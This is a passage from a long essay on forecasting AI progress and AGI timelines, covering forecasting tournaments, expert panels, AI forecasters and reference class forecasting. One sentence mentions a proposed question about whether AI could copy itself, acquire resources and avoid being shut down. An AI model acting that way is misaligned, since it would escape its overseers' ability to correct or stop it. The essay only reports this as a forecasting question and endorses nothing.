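Davidson's forecast has advantages over a bare analogy. He uses several reference classes, says how much he trusts each one, and provides an online tool that lets readers enter their own figures. He also shows that 64 years of failure are weaker evidence than they seem. Within his model, anyone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5% must have believed from the start that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

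Its main weakness is that it leaves out how close AI has come to AGI, which Davidson acknowledged is the most important evidence for some people. In 2021 he thought this evidence would lower his estimates for the next few years, because the best systems were not nearly as capable as AGI. AI systems can now do far more of the tasks in his definition of AGI, so it now favours a much higher estimate. A researcher who forecasts well above 8% because of what current systems can do is using the figure as Davidson intended, as a starting point to revise using other evidence.

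## What forecasting tournaments show about outsiders and AI experts

AI experts and outsiders revise a starting point like Davidson's very differently. Forecasting tournaments give both groups the same questions, some of which have now resolved.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI. About half of them were superforecasters. The others were experts, including AI researchers at companies and universities and people who study catastrophic risks at think tanks.

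Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts and wrote down their reasons, discussed the questions in teams, and revised their answers. Each team also wrote up its members' main arguments.

The Institute wanted to reward accuracy, but it could not pay participants for correctly forecasting human extinction. For dates after 2030, it therefore asked participants to predict the forecasts of the other experts and superforecasters, and rewarded those who came closest. It also paid bonuses for persuasive written arguments.

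The two groups disagreed most about AI. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give these medians:

| Event by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median AI expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about the other threats. The median expert put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The groups were closest on nuclear war.

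Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Some participants who commented on the announcement blamed the format. One said they often waited more than a week for feedback and by then had forgotten the question. Another said they had changed their mind in many good conversations, but perhaps never in a written comment thread.

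The experts may also have been an unusual group. One commenter pointed out that 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so those who stayed may have been especially interested in the risks. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, but only 9% of the superforecasters had.

Estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how researchers ask for them. In a separate survey, members of the public estimated extinction risk to be about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. An Institute employee guessed that tournament participants were less susceptible to this effect.

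The superforecasters in the tournament (XPT) expected slow progress too. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. The Institute then put their forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithmic progress into a model by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. The model estimates when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI capable of causing such growth. The result was about 35%, roughly nine times their direct answer. They may have doubted the model's other assumptions, or they may have thought 15% growth too strange to be likely, whatever their own forecasts implied.

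### How the forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated the probability each group had given to the results that AI systems later achieved.

| AI outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
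| Score on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI won its first Olympiad gold medal in 2025, five years earlier than experts had expected and ten years earlier than superforecasters had.

If we treat the four outcomes as yes-or-no questions, the experts' probabilities give a Brier score of about 0.58 and the superforecasters' about 0.82, both much worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. The comparison is rough because it uses group figures. The four outcomes are also a small sample, and they are not independent, since better language models raised the scores on all three benchmarks.

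Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology, expecting more progress than occurred. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines removed 0.01 million.

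In all six cases, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters, which made them less wrong about AI and more wrong about climate technology. So the gap between 24.6% and 9.7% doesn't prove that AI experts understood AI better. People who know a technology well may just tend to expect fast progress, which would make them look perceptive whenever it happens.

Across all subjects, the accuracy of the best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts.

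These results don't settle who is right about extinction, because participants who were more accurate on the resolved questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks.

### "No change" and the trend

Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that a quantity will stay the same and the other that it will keep changing at its current rate. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. The group medians showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule but none of beating the trend rule.

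Someone can predict no change, or extend the recent trend, without knowing anything about the subject, and people might call both rules "the outside view". On many questions they give nearly the same answer. If no country has used a nuclear weapon in decades, both rules predict that none will next year. But if AI systems scored 20%, 40% and 60% on a benchmark in three successive years, the no-change rule predicts 60% for the fourth year, and the trend rule predicts 80%.

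An outsider who says that dramatic change is rare is using something like the no-change rule, which worked well for much of the tournament but not for AI benchmarks. This is a practical reason to follow Kokotajlo's advice and name the forecasting method being used.

Outsiders had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks before. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several benchmarks. They expected a score of about 13% on MATH by June 2022, and the best system reached about 50%. Steinhardt wrote afterwards that he had expected even slower progress, so he would have done better to use the outsiders' forecast.

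A later survey shows how much the no-change rule and informed forecasts can differ. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, which publishes a newsletter about AI, asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The research group Epoch AI compared the median forecasts of the 421 respondents with the results.

| Benchmark | Score at the time (no-change forecast) | Median forecast | Result |
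|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems, where 1 is the level of human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The no-change forecast was too low every time, including by 48 points on OSWorld. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the FrontierMath record to 24% and the SWE-Bench record to 71.7%, but those figures were also well below the final results.

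The respondents were more like insiders than superforecasters. Of the 421, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this later were about as accurate on the survey's questions as those who expected it by 2030, which fits the tournament's finding that short-term accuracy reveals little about long-term views.

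Respondents' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Based on the reasons they gave, Epoch AI suggests that some didn't extend the existing trend and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores.

Extending a trend also requires choosing a starting point and a rate. Respondents expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple each year. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but even tripling the correct one, about $6.4 billion, gives only $19.2 billion, because revenue grew about 4.8 times. Tripling the correct figure would have been much more accurate than assuming no change, but still more than a third too low.

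The same respondents overestimated public concern about technology. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological advances as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Although their benchmark forecasts were close, they were not reliable about AI's effects on society.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

Some people thought the 2022 tournament had failed to change minds because participants were too busy to consider each other's arguments. The Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* suggested that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, was probably too little. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree.

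The organisers recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 below 1%. The other 11 participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew about AI, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Participants had one-to-one video calls with someone from the other side every two weeks, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The sceptics also read a set of arguments for AI risk and could question AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

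The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation would not recover for at least a million years. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% by the end, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

How large these shifts are depends on the scale. The starting medians were 24.9 points apart. The concerned group's median moved 5 of those points, which corresponds to a weight of advice of 0.20, while the sceptics' median moved 0.02 points, a weight of less than 0.001. But percentage points hide changes in small probabilities, because going from 0.10% to 0.12% raises the risk by a fifth. A fairer scale uses log odds:

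log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end | Log odds at the start | Log odds at the end | Weight on the log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | −6.91 | −6.72 | 0.03 |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | −1.10 | −1.39 | 0.05 |

On this scale, the two groups moved by similar amounts, and both weights are far below the 0.39 average in judge-advisor experiments. The weights are calculated from changes in group medians, so they don't show how much weight any individual gave the other side.

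Even these small shifts overstate how far people persuaded each other. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts. Three cited growing interest in AI risk among the public and policymakers after the recent release of GPT-4. One cited a better understanding of how often other species had died out after humans arrived, another moved some probability from extinction to AI taking control, and the sixth gave no reason. Five sceptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose.

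Participants understood the arguments they rejected. In a survey at the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and the lists mostly matched what the other side had written. This is hard to reconcile with Yaniv's explanation that people discount advice because they don't know the reasons behind it. But the organisers chose participants who strongly disagreed, so most had probably already thought about the subject and formed their views.

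Part of the dispute was about base rates. The sceptics thought rapid extinction unlikely because the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from cases in which less intelligent species died out after a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans got there. Each side had a reference class that supported its own answer, and they still hadn't settled which class to use after 80 hours of work. Yudkowsky called this kind of dispute "reference class tennis".

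The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 questions that would resolve by 2030 and might change participants' minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 points to 21.5. Sceptics wanted real demonstrations of danger, whereas concerned participants gave more weight to theoretical arguments.

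Another highly informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their views. A researcher who dismisses a superforecaster's estimate might take the same estimate more seriously if it came from a colleague.

The groups disagreed less about what AI would eventually be able to do. Sceptics gave AI a 90% chance of outperforming people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and concerned participants gave it 88%. But the median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among concerned participants and 2450 among sceptics.

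### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a panel about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the experts as highly cited AI scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and influential policy specialists. The panel also includes members of the public and superforecasters, who could qualify by finishing in the top 2% in a year of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency.

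The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in the eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than experts on every question. The time-horizon questions in the table concern METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, with length measured by the time a human expert would need.

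| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year the time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Year of AGI, if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 2047 | not reported |

The survey defined AGI as a commercially available system that does at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than 90% of professionals, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists.

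Together, those figures imply that a typical superforecaster would put the chance of AGI by 2047 at roughly 40%. After the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The two surveys used different definitions and probably included different people, so changed opinions may not explain all of the difference.

The Institute also asked how important AI will be in 2040, and measured directly how opinions changed. Panellists assigned probabilities to levels on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between the groups halved, and the superforecasters' final average was almost the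 same as the experts' had been nine months earlier.

Across both groups, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer, and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. The superforecasters may have responded to AI's progress, to the experts' views or to both, but the survey doesn't separate these causes.

Both groups probably underestimated how fast AI would improve. When the survey opened, the longest time horizon was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was 18 minutes short of the experts' forecast for the end of the year, which was still more than seven months away.

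Leaders of AI companies expect AGI much sooner than the panel does. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that some expect it between 2027 and 2030. A Gizmodo article, *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, reports that most of the panel's experts doubted that AI would reach superintelligence by the end of the decade. Company leaders see new models before outsiders do, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also need to attract investors.

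Different definitions account for some of the disagreement. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of human work. These dates were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey the year before. But Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. They point out that the field has few resolved forecasts for checking anyone's calibration.

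### What researchers can conclude about their own forecasts

An AI researcher in 2022 would have been right to discount the superforecasters' views on benchmarks. The experts gave the four AI outcomes an average probability of 24.6%. If she had started there and moved halfway toward the superforecasters, she would have ended up at about 17%, further from what happened.

This doesn't justify a general rule that outsiders underestimate AI progress. On the panel's questions about time horizons and AGI, the superforecasters now predict slightly faster progress than the experts, so a researcher who moved their dates earlier would end up further from her colleagues' forecasts. She would do better to ask what a forecast is based on. If an outsider's low figure assumes that things will stay as they are, she can point to how badly that assumption did on benchmarks in 2025. If it comes from a trend,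 she needs a reason to expect the trend to speed up or slow down.

Ignoring outsiders altogether would also waste information. In the tournament, the median of many forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. That result combines all 38 questions, not just those about AI, so it may not hold as strongly for AI.

Participants in these studies forecast AI milestones, such as when AI would win a gold medal, but not the outcomes of projects, such as when they would finish a paper or whether an experiment would work. AI researchers have also tended to err in opposite directions on the two kinds of question. NeurIPS authors in 2021 were far too optimistic about their own papers, while the tournament's experts a year later were far too pessimistic about AI progress on benchmarks.

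Both errors can occur together because a field advances through its most successful projects. Suppose 300 groups each have an independent 1% chance of making a breakthrough. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. An outsider who predicts no breakthrough will probably be wrong, even though a prediction that any one group will fail has a 99% chance of being right.

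## What makes people and institutions use an outside forecast

Psychologists have tested several ways to get people to give outside estimates more weight. Some governments and companies have also tried to build such estimates into their decisions.

### Hiding the subject until the evidence is in

People discount other people's estimates in favour of their own. *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) tested what happens when people have no estimate of their own. Students were asked how many calories there were in 20 foods, such as a bowl of cooked rice. Some gave a first estimate, saw five estimates drawn at random from earlier participants, and then gave a final answer. The others saw a letter in place of the food's name and six estimates by people who had known what the food was.

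The students who didn't know what they were judging were more accurate than those who did. Those who knew kept their first answer 52.5% of the time. Although they had six estimates, including their own, they did slightly worse than someone who averaged two estimates picked at random.

Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel then ran two variations. In one, they did not ask anyone for a first estimate. In the other, the students who had seen only a letter learned the food's name after answering and could change their answer.

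| Experiment | Students | Average error when they knew the food (calories) | Average error when they didn't | Error from averaging all the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who knew the food gave a first estimate | 67 | 76 | 66 | 55 |
| Nobody gave a first estimate | 89 | 76 | 66 | 54 |
| Name revealed afterwards | 92 | 78 | 64, then 66 after learning the name | 57 |

In the last experiment, students changed about 80% of their answers after learning the food's name. Their confidence rose from 44% to 60%, but their accuracy did not improve. In all three experiments, the students who knew the food from the start were more confident and less accurate than the other students.

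The middle row suggests that looking up the base rate before making her own forecast may not be enough for a researcher. Those students saw other people's estimates before giving any of their own, but knowing the food still made them less accurate. Nobody appears to have tried a closer equivalent, in which a colleague would show the researcher how long a set of past projects took, ask her to forecast another one like them, and only then tell her that it is hers.

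Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel accept that hiding the subject from the person judging it is difficult outside a laboratory, and that it matters less when that person knows more than the advisors. Their example of a practical version is a panel of physicians that wrote guidelines for gallbladder surgery. The administrator had to combine the members' opinions with an averaging formula and could not add a personal opinion. In *When guessing what another person would say is better*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested a simpler approach, asking people what someone else would answer.

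### Building the reference class oneself

People may take a base rate more seriously if they assemble it themselves. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters* describes an exercise in which a group at a private-equity firm forecast the return on a current investment by tracing the steps it would take to meet its targets. Their median forecast was about 50%. They then filled in a table of similar kinds of investment, with the average return for each kind and how the current investment compared in quality. They saw from the table that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments.

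The investors then cut their forecasts sharply, according to Simple Model's *Challenges Forecasting Private Equity Returns*, which retells the story from David Epstein's book *Range*. This retelling describes a smaller gap, in which investors forecast returns 50% higher on their own deals than on similar ones. The lower forecasts fitted past results better, but neither account reports what the investments eventually earned, so those forecasts may not have been more accurate.

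Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012) provide stronger evidence in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*. They found that a reference class performed better in private-equity decisions than a few analogies the decision maker already knew. They also forecast film revenue by combining a reference class with ratings of each past film's similarity to the new one. This method beat regression, the standard technique of fitting a formula to past data.

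Dan Lovallo, who wrote the 1993 article on inside and outside views with Kahneman, explains the film study in McKinsey's podcast *How to take the ‘outside view’*. The researchers chose about 40 past films with a similar genre, cast and story. Ordinary people then rated how similar each was to the new film, based only on a poster and a line or two of description, and received a free cinema ticket in return. When the researchers added these ratings to the usual data, such as the budget, the average error was 25%.

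A lab could forecast how long a new project will take by averaging the durations of past projects, weighted by ratings of their similarity to the new one. Suppose three past projects took 8, 14 and 24 months, and their similarity ratings are 5, 3 and 2. The forecast is (8 × 5 + 14 × 3 + 24 × 2) / 10 = 13 months, compared with about 15 if all three count equally. A hopeful researcher can give the fastest projects the highest ratings, so someone with no stake in the project should do the rating, as the cinemagoers did.

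Lovallo's comparison with the film industry is less reliable than his study. He offered the method to the head of a studio, who said the studio's average error was 100%. But the studio head's examples were films expected to earn $100 million that earned $50 million or $150 million, an error of 50% of the forecast. The method may therefore have only halved the error, though Lovallo told him it would cut it by three-quarters.

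Building a reference class need not take long. In 2004 Kalev Sepp, a former US special-forces officer, collected 53 past counterinsurgency conflicts to compare with the war in Iraq. This took little more than 36 hours according to McKinsey Quarterly, though Lovallo has given figures of both 48 and 72 hours. Most research groups have time to list their last 20 projects.

### Training people to use base rates

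The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won a forecasting competition that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2010 to 2015. It gave some of its forecasters about an hour of training in recognising common biases and starting from base rates. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of the untrained forecasters.

A 10% improvement is large for an hour of training, but small for people as overconfident as the NeurIPS authors. It would have lowered the male authors' score from 0.40 to 0.36, while using the acceptance rate as their forecast would have scored about 0.19. The training also covered more than base rates, so base rates may not account for all of the improvement. And the forecasters were volunteers answering questions about world politics, with no plans of their own to defend.

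### Letting people change the forecast a little

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether people would accept a statistical forecast they knew was imperfect if they could adjust it. Participants predicted real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test from nine facts about each student, and could earn a bonus for accuracy. Everyone learned that a statistical model using the same facts was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average, and most then chose between the model's forecasts and their own.

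The researchers randomly varied how much people could change the model's forecasts if they chose to use them. They ran the experiment with 288 people in a university laboratory and then with 816 people online.

| What people could do with the model's forecasts | Chose the model, laboratory | Chose the model, online |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32% | 47% |
| Change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount | 73% | not tested |
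| Change each forecast by up to 10 percentiles | 76% | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 5 percentiles | not tested | 71% |
| Change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles | not tested | 68% |

People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly seemed to care how much. Those who could change each forecast by up to 2 percentiles changed it by only 1.3 on average. The groups that could adjust the model's forecasts made smaller errors than the groups that could not, because more of their members chose to use the model.

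A third experiment, with 818 people, found that this acceptance lasted after people saw how far off their forecasts had been. Participants made ten forecasts, got this feedback, and chose a method for ten more. Of those who had been able to adjust the model in the first round, 30% chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to. People who had the option of adjusting the model by up to 10 percentiles in the second round also made smaller errors than people who could adjust it as much as they liked.

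Letting people adjust forecasts also made them more willing to use human advice. In a further experiment, the share of people who chose another person's forecasts rose from 21% to 41% when they could adjust the forecasts by up to 5 percentiles, and the share who chose a model's forecasts rose from 46% to 69%.

A lab could start each project from the base rate and let the researcher move it by a fixed amount. Suppose the base rate is 18 months, her plan says 6, and she may move the base rate by up to 3 months. The lowest forecast she can give is 15, so the base rate gets a weight of at least 0.75. Whether this helps depends on how good the base rate is. In the earlier example of a researcher who is 6 months too optimistic on average, the best weight was 0.45. A weight of 0.75 gives an average squared error of about 39, compared with 52 if she ignores the base rate and 29 if she gives it a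 weight of 0.39, the average in judge-advisor experiments.

A tight limit on how far people can adjust the model's forecast would help those who would otherwise ignore the base rate and hurt those who would have compromised sensibly. Since the size of the limit barely affected whether participants accepted the model, a lab can probably set the limit for accuracy alone. Dietvorst and colleagues warn that a tight limit may not help when forecasters know something important that the model does not. They tested students and online workers, and suggest that studying professional forecasters would be especially informative.

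### When the outside forecast comes from a machine

Laboratory participants often give advice more weight when they believe an algorithm produced it, but the national security professionals whom Logg and colleagues tested did not. Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, studied an eight-month tournament in which volunteers forecast things like the exchange rate between the South Korean won and the dollar. Some volunteers also saw a statistical model's forecast, which was close to a base rate because it used past data and recent trends, but they gave it very little weight.

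The study did not record first estimates, so the researchers inferred the weight of advice by comparing people who saw the model's forecast with people who did not. If people without the model average 40%, the model's forecast is 70%, and people who see it average 44%, the weight is roughly 4/30, or 0.13. The average weight in the study was 0.14. The more skilled half of the forecasters gave the model a weight of about 0.15, and the less skilled half about 0.07.

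The forecasters also gave more weight to the model's forecasts when these matched what they probably already believed, and this tendency was almost twice as strong among less skilled forecasters. It reduced accuracy only slightly, mostly on questions where the model performed poorly.

Low trust in the models was also partly justified, because they were not reliably better than people. Abeliuk and colleagues concluded that forecasters should rely mainly on their own judgment unless they have strong grounds to expect the model to do better. Skilled forecasters could partly tell when it would, and gave it more weight on the questions where it outperformed most people. The method also can't distinguish someone who is very sure of her own view from someone who distrusts the model.

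AI systems based on language models can now forecast far more kinds of question than those statistical models could. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters led AI systems by 20 points in a comparison on the forecasting website Metaculus in the second quarter of 2025. Later that year, superforecasters still led the best models by 0.017 in Brier score on the forecasting benchmark ForecastBench. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* estimated that the models would catch up in November 2026.

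AI systems caught up with superforecasters sooner than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that the difference between the best AI systems and the superforecasters' median was too small to tell them apart. On Metaculus, people and AI systems compete on about 50 questions each season. In the last tournament to finish before the summer of 2026, people took the top two places and an AI system came third.

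Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that ForecastBench takes its superforecaster scores from a single round in 2024, so it compares the models with superforecasters' past performance. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, but the point is fair, and the Institute planned a new round for the autumn of 2026.

Dominus (2026) notes in *The Copier Line* that ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price on questions taken from prediction markets. By 11 August, it had tested 527 forecasters, and 442 of them had done worse on these questions than they would have by copying the price. After allowing for the number of forecasters tested, none had clearly beaten it. The superforecasters' median was one of the two that came closest, so this weakness affects the human scores too. Most research projects have no market price, so a good score on market questions doesn't show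 how well an AI system would forecast those projects.

Equalling superforecasters is also a modest achievement on questions about AI, since superforecasters in 2022 were worse than AI experts at forecasting progress on AI benchmarks. The evidence on research projects is limited but encouraging. The AI readers in *rTaste* forecast the results of AI agents' experiments more accurately than the base rate.

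The clearest advantage of AI forecasters may be their price. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of an AI system from the company FutureSearch on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections such as colds. The system put the chance of halving US infections by 2040 at 7%. Its forecast took five minutes and cost $8, whereas a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. A second AI system said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%.

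The same writer asked the systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, which is a goal of his own movement. They gave it a 1% and a 2.2% chance. He decided that AI systems don't forecast this kind of question well, and added that AI experts had beaten superforecasters on AI before. He then admitted that this was "a bad look" in an essay about other people's refusal to trust these systems. Both reasons are respectable, but he did not apply them to the question about the common cold, which also concerns a distant and unusual event.

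One person's reaction is only an anecdote, but no published experiment appears to have given experts a modern AI system's forecasts of their own projects and measured how much the experts revised their estimates. Such an experiment would now be easy to run because the forecasts are cheap.

### Why accurate forecasts go unused

An organisation can have an accurate forecasting system and still ignore it. In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network, where staff traded points on the outcomes of world events. About 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts, which were more accurate than the predictions in traditional intelligence reports. The agencies also funded the Good Judgment Project, whose forecasts were even more accurate.

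Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (2022), in *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, found that US intelligence analysts had made almost no use of the prediction market or the Good Judgment Project's forecasts. One person they interviewed estimated that analysts cited the market in 10 to 20 finished reports before its funding ended in 2020. Nobody they interviewed knew of any attempt to put the project's forecasts into a finished report, although the agencies did circulate its training module on how to forecast.

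To find out why, they interviewed 25 national security professionals who knew about the two programmes, including analysts, military planners and former senior officials.

| Obstacle | Share who mentioned it | A typical complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | Analysts gain nothing by using the forecasts, and no office is responsible for them |
| Lack of interest | 56% | Decision makers can't see what to do with a probability |
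| Doubts about accuracy | 48% | Analysts and officials don't know the forecasts' track record |
| Difficulty of use | 8% | Busy analysts have no time to try a new system |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | People distrust a method they can't follow |

Some bureaucratic obstacles were about status. The market gave a junior analyst's forecast the same value as a senior analyst's, and one interviewee thought middle managers feared a permanent record of their mistakes. Another said that shared responsibility in government leaves no one responsible.

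The lack of interest came partly from doubts about usefulness. One interviewee argued that most important foreign policy choices don't depend on whether a risk is 20% or 40%, and another said the designers had tried to make analysis "more accurate rather than more useful". A research funder could raise the same objection to a forecast that would not change which projects it funds.

Interviewees thought that one senior supporter could do much to get the crowd's forecast used, because analysts would have a reason to include it if a high-ranking official asked to see it. One interviewee believed that a few stories about forecasts that had changed an important decision would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy.

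The percentages are rough. Samotin and colleagues coded answers to a question about how best to make new forecasting programmes permanent, which is more likely to prompt answers about budgets and sponsors than about confusing software. They counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them thought it was relevant. They found interviewees through their own contacts with forecasting projects, so the sample leaves out people who had never heard of the forecasts. With 25 interviews, the gap between 60% and 48% is three people. The gap between the top three obstacles and the bottom two is much more reliable.

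Almost nobody blamed not knowing the reasons behind the forecasts, which is Yaniv's explanation for people's reluctance to take advice. Judge-advisor experiments measure how people use an estimate they have been shown, but in the agencies most estimates never reached the people who could have used them.

### Rewards for promising too much

A person can also have good reasons to avoid an accurate forecast. The studio head turned down Lovallo's method even though he did not doubt that it worked. He chose 12 films a year, expected to have the job for only a few years, and did not want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

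Researchers face a similar temptation when they compete for money, but the winning forecast can be too early even if no team is biased or dishonest. Suppose five teams apply for a grant, and the funder chooses the one that promises the earliest result. All five projects would take the same time, and the teams' forecasts are right on average, with errors that have a standard deviation of 4 months. The earliest of the five forecasts will be too early by about 1.16 standard deviations on average, or 4.7 months, so the winner will usually run late.

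When funders favor short forecasts, teams have a reason to shorten theirs further, and an honest team that quotes the base rate will tend to lose out on funding. Better information won't fix this if the teams already know how long the work will take. Flyvbjerg attributes inaccurate forecasts for large construction projects partly to optimism and partly to strategic misrepresentation, in which planners understate costs to get a project approved. In a study by Buehler and colleagues, students were just as optimistic when they knew someone would check their forecasts, but no funding depended on those forecasts.

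A funder could reduce the reward for optimism by judging each team's forecasts against its record, or it could replace every team's estimated completion date with one based on similar past projects. Either way, the outside forecast has to reach the person who allocates the money, who has more reason to want it than the applicant does.

### Making an outside forecast compulsory

Governments have gone furthest with outside forecasts in public works. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) sets out a method called reference class forecasting. The planner chooses a reference class of similar past projects, calculates each project's cost overrun as a percentage of its original budget, and ranks the overruns from smallest to largest. She then decides what risk of going over budget is acceptable and raises her own estimate by the matching percentage, known as the uplift.

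The 2004 plan for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 was an early use of an outside forecast. The line's estimated cost was about £255 million before any allowance for risk. Half of comparable rail projects had gone over budget by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%.

| Budget | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate with no allowance | | £255 million |
| Promoters' budget, with their own allowance | 255 + 64 | about £320 million |
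| Budget with a 50% risk of an overrun | 255 × 1.40 | £357 million |
| Budget with a 20% risk of an overrun | 255 × 1.57 | £400 million |

A review of the plan concluded that the promoters might have underestimated the cost. According to *Reference class forecasting*, the line opened three years late, in 2014, and cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices. The method's estimate was closer than the promoters', but even its more cautious budget was £228 million too low. The line that opened also differed slightly from the one planned in 2004.

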